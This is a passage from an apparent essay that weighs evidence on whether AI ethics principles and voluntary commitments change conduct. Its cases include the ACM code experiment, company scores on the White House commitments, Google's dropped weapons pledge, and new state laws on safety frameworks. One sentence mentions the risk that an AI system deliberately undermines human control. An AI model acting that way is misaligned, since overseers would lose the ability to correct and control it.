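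In 2020 Haas and Gießler found practical enforcement mechanisms in ten of more than 160 documents. The share is small on either figure, but most of the documents could hardly have had such a mechanism. A charity, for example, cannot punish a government that ignores its recommendations. If recommendations are excluded, eight of the remaining 52 documents are binding, or about 15%.

Even "binding" is a generous label for some of the eight entries on AlgorithmWatch's list. One is Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) said that eight outside experts would meet four times that year to consider difficult questions under the company's principles. Bryson (2019), a council member, wrote in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that members had expected to test a proposed policy on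 face recognition at the first meeting. Google ended the council on 4 April, before that meeting. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, adds that the council would have had no power to veto or halt a project. It may still have fitted AlgorithmWatch's definition on paper, because its members could have questioned Google's decisions.

The classification could also miss mechanisms that a document does not mention. Google's 2018 principles count as a voluntary commitment, although the company said it had internal processes for applying them.

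Carlos Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University found a much higher share in their 2021 database of soft law on AI. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, they report that about 30% of its 634 programmes, published between 2001 and 2019, publicly mention enforcement or implementation mechanisms. This test is looser than AlgorithmWatch's. The mechanisms described in *Soft law 2.0*, an article about the same database, include staff training, a budget, a committee and a "champion" who promotes the programme within the organisation. A training course would not catch a breach, as verification by a third party might. The database also covers more than guidelines. Only 158 of the programmes are sets of principles, and the others include 60 standards and 16 certification or voluntary programmes.

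Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, compared 100 statements of principles from 29 countries with 121 "implementations" from 14 countries. They concluded that effective tools and practical training were lacking. But their list of implementations is a poor measure of how far the principles have been applied. Most of its 20 laws concern data protection or privacy, and 11 of them date from before 2016, the earliest year from which the study included principles. The guidelines on the list include the 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues, which surveyed existing principles and did not implement them.

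### Evidence on developers and companies

An enforcement mechanism matters only if it affects what people do, and a document without one might still influence them. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has such an influence. The code covers computing in general, not just AI.

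The researchers asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. They randomly assigned 78 participants to read a short version of the ACM code and a statement that the code was the backbone of the company's culture. The other 90 read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then responded to 11 situations, most based on real dilemmas that developers had described online, by choosing one of two actions or "unsure".

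The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. In one situation, a developer could download data to a personal drive to continue working at home or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 41 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to stay, as did 47 of the 56 who had not (84% in both groups).

This is good evidence that showing people a code once does little, but not that codes never work. The sample was too small to detect a modest effect, and participants reported what they would do, not what they had done. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that message. No one faced a penalty for ignoring the code. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there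 was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

One situation in the study resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests. In a side finding, none of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write such software, and the other students were significantly more likely to be willing. The students who mentioned it were not a random group, so they may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, a well-known example of a failure may influence developers more than a list of rules.

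The most detailed evidence on companies comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to help people identify AI-generated images and audio, and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence on each, up to the end of 2024. Two of them scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

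The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average can't exceed 21%.

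These scores could be too low or too high. A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish any. Companies also have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. But several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they made no models that produce them. Meta got credit for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

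A bigger problem is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 reported what their models could do, but they might have done so anyway because customers want that information. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish what they did to meet each commitment, partly to show whether the commitments changed anything. The White House had created no mechanism for monitoring compliance.

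### Google's withdrawn pledge

An issuer can also withdraw a voluntary commitment. In February 2025 Google published new principles that omitted its 2018 promises not to use AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance, as Fortune (2025) reported.

In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the revision, Google said that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead in a global competition to develop it. The new principles have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google still says it will act consistently with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and will assess whether the benefits of its work substantially outweigh the risks. The post does not mention the deleted promises. Senator Markey's office criticised this omission in a letter and called the new language vague.

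Google's revised principles are much harder to break because Google itself judges whether benefits outweigh risks. Under the earlier ban on weapons work, an outsider who knew the terms of a contract could check whether it complied.

In April 2026 Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over the company's military contracts with the United States and Israel. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner, another former employee, describes trying to stop the Pentagon deal from inside the company and writes that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, insisted that the AI principles "haven't changed". Google (2026) wrote in its annual report on responsible AI that the principles still guided its work and that it had updated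 them the year before.

Google's removal of its 2018 pledge shows that a company can drop its most specific promise without any legal obstacle. The change would not affect a count of guidelines, since Google had one set of principles both before and after the revision. The removal is also some evidence that the pledge mattered, because a company has little reason to delete a promise that does not limit it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the contract would have broken the pledge, because the pledge did not rule out all military work and the contract is classified. The order of events also does not prove that Google dropped the pledge to win the contract.

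### The case against principles

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that principles would have limited influence on AI. AI guidelines had converged on principles much like the four classic ones of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Mittelstadt argued that such principles work in medicine because of four conditions that AI development lacks.

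One difference is that doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. The company that builds software for criminal sentencing, the court that uses it and the defendant may all want different things, and the company's main duty is to its shareholders. Hospitals and drug companies also need money, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from putting profit ahead of patients. This makes the argument depend less on shared aims and more on law. Mittelstadt accepts this, writing that the approach "could be deemed successful" if AI ethics led to regulation with clear duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes.

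Medicine also has centuries of professional history. AI developers come from many disciplines, and even software engineering, the closest comparison, has no general licensing system or well-defined standard of care. On its own, this shows that AI ethics is young, not that it will fail. Early AI guidelines could improve as medical ones did. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, dealt only with professional conduct, and some of the main rules of research ethics came only after Nazi medical experiments and the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study. Mittelstadt is doubtful because AI developers may never see the effects of their decisions, and faults can rarely be traced to one person. Both problems make it harder for a profession to learn from its failures.

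The third condition is a set of proven methods for turning principles into practice. Medicine has ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents, so doctors rarely have to reason directly from a word like "justice". AI developers mostly have to decide for themselves what "fair" means. Mittelstadt's most important point here is that agreement on a principle does not carry over to the rules people derive from it. Even if everyone supports fairness, that support does not justify the particular test of fair lending a bank adopts. This seems right, and it greatly limits what we can conclude from the convergence the coded reviews found.

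Principles may still serve a more modest purpose by putting a subject on the agenda and giving developers, lawyers and campaigners a common vocabulary for discussing it. Mittelstadt says they provide such a vocabulary in medicine. AlgorithmWatch sees a similar influence in AI, noting that companies and institutions now discuss bias and fairness almost by default when they introduce a system. Guidelines may have contributed to this change, but scandals such as the one over COMPAS could have had the same effect without them.

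The fourth condition is legal and professional accountability. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), summarising Mittelstadt's argument, explains that doctors who practise unethically face real penalties. The evidence from AI supports Mittelstadt here, since few guidelines have an enforcement mechanism, nobody had the job of monitoring the White House commitments, and Google could drop its pledge. But this is a reason to add enforcement rather than give up on principles, and the word "alone" in Mittelstadt's title allows for that.

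Munn calls AI principles useless, arguing that they are meaningless because their key terms are ambiguous, isolated because the industry and its training courses largely ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. Munn also considers them dangerous because they divert money and people from better approaches.

The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. Munn cites the ACM experiment as showing that developers did not change how they worked, but participants responded to imaginary situations and were not observed at work. Munn also cites interviews at five companies, where all participants agreed that ethics was important but said that their development practices did not take it into account. The result is striking, but the sample is very small. Issuers could also correct the faults by making vague guidelines specific or letting an outside body check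 compliance. Munn proposes auditing as one alternative, but some guidelines already recommend it, and auditors need a standard to audit against, which a good guideline could supply.

The charge of ethics washing is more plausible, at least for companies. It holds that such documents are for show or meant to fend off regulation. Mittelstadt finds the charge hard to dismiss because AI ethics initiatives have mostly produced vague principles with few specific recommendations, and adds that companies' promises to regulate themselves still give policymakers a reason not to legislate. Haas and Gießler ask whether guidelines that nobody can apply or enforce do more harm than having none.

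Guidelines written to avoid regulation can still change an organisation's conduct. *Soft law 2.0* treats the wish to avoid regulation as a useful incentive and gives the example of video game publishers, who created an age-rating system to keep the government out of their industry. Guidelines should be judged by whether the organisation changes what it does, but for most AI guidelines nobody has checked.

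It is also unclear whether guidelines delayed legislation or helped lawmakers prepare it. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) describes soft law as the dominant form of AI governance at first, now joined by binding laws. The European Commission's expert group, for example, published its ethics guidelines in 2019, five years before the EU adopted the AI Act. That order of events is consistent with the guidelines giving legislators concepts to work with, but also with governments waiting longer to legislate because the guidelines existed.

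### Laws that require published frameworks

California and New York have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety documents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the New York law applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and they can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. California also requires published frameworks, gives developers 15 days to report incidents and protects whistleblowers.

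A safety framework is much narrower than a set of ethics principles. It can set out procedures for testing and protecting a model, whereas principles usually name broad values such as fairness or dignity. Google updated its Frontier Safety Framework on the same day in 2025 that it announced its new AI principles, and describes it as a set of protocols for staying ahead of risks from powerful models. The framework covers security against theft, procedures to prevent the misuse of dangerous capabilities, and the risk that an AI system might deliberately undermine human control. Many of the organisations that have published ethics guidelines, including public bodies and small companies, do not develop powerful models and have no duty to publish a safety framework.

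The two laws provide some of the accountability that Mittelstadt found missing, since a state can penalise a developer that publishes no framework or fails to report an incident. They also require some of the public evidence that Wang and colleagues could not find. But each company writes its own framework, so the contents may not be demanding. It is too early to know whether the laws will change what developers do, because California's is less than a year old and New York's has not taken effect.
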